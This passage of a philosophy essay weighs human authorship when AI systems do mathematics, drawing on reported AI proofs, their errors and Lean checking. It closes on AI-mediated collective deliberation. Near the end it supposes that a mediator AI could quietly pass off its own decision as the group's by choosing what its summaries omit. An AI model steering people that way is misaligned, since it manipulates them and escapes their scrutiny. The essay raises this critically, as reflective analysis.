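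### Three futures

Suppose three futures have the same number of people in the year 3000, the same level of happiness, and a complete theory of nature.

- In Spectators, AI systems do all the science and people watch.
- In Partners, people and AI systems do it together, and neither could have done it alone.
- In Drift, nobody is trying to understand nature. Automated institutions pay for research because their funding rules reward it, the results pile up, and neither people nor AI systems decide where any of it should go.

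Mathematics offers an early glimpse of Spectators. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of new results from an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372. That is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model tried. Humans played a small part. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt for each problem and used about three hours of computing per solution on average.

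Some of the results were wrong. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

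About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof.

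A valid Lean proof may still prove something other than what mathematicians wanted to know, so somebody has to check that it proves the intended statement. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the new results. A related error had already turned up in OpenAI's September solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, so there may be two different proofs.

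By late November, computers had checked some results that people did not yet understand. OpenAI had asked five physicists to assess a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they accepted the computer-checked Lean version on 10 November but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit disputes the result's importance in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, arguing that the official statement of the problem specifically excludes this kind of proof.

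Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day, and every step passed. They expected to spend months working out what they could learn from it.

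#### Who achieved the proofs?

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call it an "achievement gap" when machines produce valuable results and people can no longer take much credit for them. They judge how great an achievement is by how valuable the result is, how far it is due to what the person did rather than to luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted freely.

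Suppose an employee gives an AI an open problem, goes to lunch and comes back to a proof. The result may be very valuable, and nobody forced her to do it. But it took her almost no effort, and her contribution was a little like buying a winning lottery ticket. The engineers who built the model have a better claim to credit, but their achievement was building the model. Danaher and Nyholm make this point about the programmers of AlphaGo, who built the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 but didn't find its winning moves.

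Spectators is better in one respect than the imaginary history in which the theory turns up in an alien library on the Moon, because earlier mathematicians keep more of the credit. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College regards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. On Kauppinen's account, Balaban's life may even have gone better because the model built on his work.

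The people who come later suffer the loss. Caraiani's colleague Dongryul Kim, a researcher at the start of his career, found that one of OpenAI's proofs was directly relevant to his work. He told the Financial Times it was good that the problem had been solved, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

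Danaher and Nyholm grant that effort counts towards an achievement, but not if you make a task harder for no reason. A mathematician who carries on by hand and spends thirty years proving what a model proved in three hours has not achieved more than someone who reads the model's proof, unless hers explains something that the model's doesn't. At present, hers could easily do so. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. In Spectators, science reaches the goal that Knutzen has in mind only if someone understands the finished theory, and people who study the theory until they understand it are doing more than watching.

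People might also achieve just as much overall if they stopped doing mathematics. They might put the same effort into running a town well or bringing up children, and some would be better at that than they were at mathematics. So the argument from lost authorship works only if the new achievements are worth less or are less connected to what earlier people began. The second seems likely, since someone who leaves number theory to run a town is no longer continuing the work of earlier mathematicians such as Sophie Germain.

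#### Working together

Partners avoids much of this loss. In an article that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao looks forward to a "big mathematics" of large collaborations, in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Something like this already happens. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy told the Financial Times that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for forty years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. On Velleman's view, the answer may have redeemed some of those years.

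Partners is better than Spectators if human authorship has any value, but how much better depends on how humans and machines divide the work. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish people who direct machines from people who maintain them or follow their instructions. They compare those who do maintenance to a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. A mathematician who chooses the problems and sees why the answers matter is like the musician, while one who spends her days checking whether Lean files match their titles is closer to the crew.

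Partners may also be hard to sustain. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would apply to laboratories too, since a laboratory that waited for people to do the creative part would fall behind one that didn't. People might then have to choose Partners deliberately and accept slower progress. If the research was on malaria, they ought not to accept much delay.

#### Nobody decides

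Arendt's objection seems most damaging in Drift, because so much of history was also unplanned, including the first states and global warming. But people could respond to what they had caused, as they did when CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. In Drift, events would continue, but people would no longer be acting in them. They might read about a similar danger and find that nothing they did made any difference.

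If only the human role in history matters, Drift and Spectators are equally bad. Yet many people would probably find Drift bleaker. In Spectators, the AI systems may at least be trying to understand nature, so somebody's efforts lead to the final theory. This preference is some evidence that people value the connection between effort and result even when the effort isn't human.

It isn't very good evidence, though. We know that a world in which nobody can correct mistakes is likely to go badly, and it is hard to keep in mind that the world in this example doesn't. So we may be imagining unequal welfare without noticing, as in Feldman's objection to the rising life.

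### Could AI systems run the next leg?

If effort matters no matter who makes it, perhaps we should think of AI systems as later runners in Knutzen's relay. People carried mathematics from Euclid to Balaban, and AI systems have carried it on since then. Simon thought no single subject could persist from our era to that of beings who replaced us, but a relay doesn't need one, because each runner only has to take over from the one before.

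In September 2026 more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports their warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. According to Vedomosti, they think an AI's idea never becomes fully alive unless trained mathematicians develop it and fit it into the rest of the subject, and they fear that people could stop passing mathematics on to one another. People pass on an understanding of proofs as well as the proofs themselves. If no human can follow a model's proof, people can't pass on an understanding of it, even if the model can pass the proof to another model.

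This shows that people might stop taking part in the work, but not that the work would end. Whether AI systems count as participants depends partly on what they are like. If a model cares about nothing, it doesn't meet Wolf's condition for having a meaningful project, and it seems more like very good equipment than a member of the team. If it does care, we have to ask whether it takes part willingly, because forced labour didn't make enslaved people members of Hans Sloane's team. OpenAI's prompts told the model to resolve each problem even if it was open. An AI system might be glad to prove theorems all day, but nobody has a reliable way to find out.

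Suppose we found out that the systems were willing and cared about the work. The second premise would then be hard to defend on the impersonal account, because the project would have worthy participants and would reach its goal. Someone who still insisted on human participants would need a reason other than favouring their own kind. Finneron-Burns would defend that kind of partiality. If she is right, human authorship matters to us, but a future without it is not worse from every point of view. Even if the people in Spectators were right to cheer, they would still have lost their own part in the work.

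### Could AI help humanity decide?

AI might also give people more authorship of the human story than they have ever had. Humanity has no procedure for making decisions as a whole, and software that could collect the views of billions of people might provide one. Arendt, however, thought mankind could never become an agent.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early, small-scale test of such software, an AI system trained to act as a mediator. People wrote down their opinions on a social or political issue, the system drafted a statement of what the group had in common, the members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their own views often moved closer together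 as well. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the system gave dissenters a prominent place in its statements instead of just siding with the majority.

In principle, the method could include everyone. If eight billion people discussed a question in groups of five, and the system then combined the groups' statements five at a time, fifteen rounds would produce a single statement. By the tenth round, each statement would represent nearly ten million people. The system could also provide the kind of check that Pettit requires by comparing the result with earlier ones and pointing out, for example, that people had agreed to cut emissions but rejected every way of doing it.

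The experiment is a long way from this. Agreeing on a statement is easier than acting on it, and none of the groups had to keep to what they agreed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well such systems support deliberation. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people find it harder to coordinate.

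A successful mediator might also lead people to adopt a decision that was really the mediator's, because whoever summarises a discussion chooses what to leave out, as Ana's daughter did at the funeral. In a group of five, each member can see whether the summary is fair to her, but nobody could check a summary of eight billion opinions this way. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. People would keep more of the authorship if the system only showed them where their views conflicted and left them to settle the conflicts themselves, though this would take much longer.
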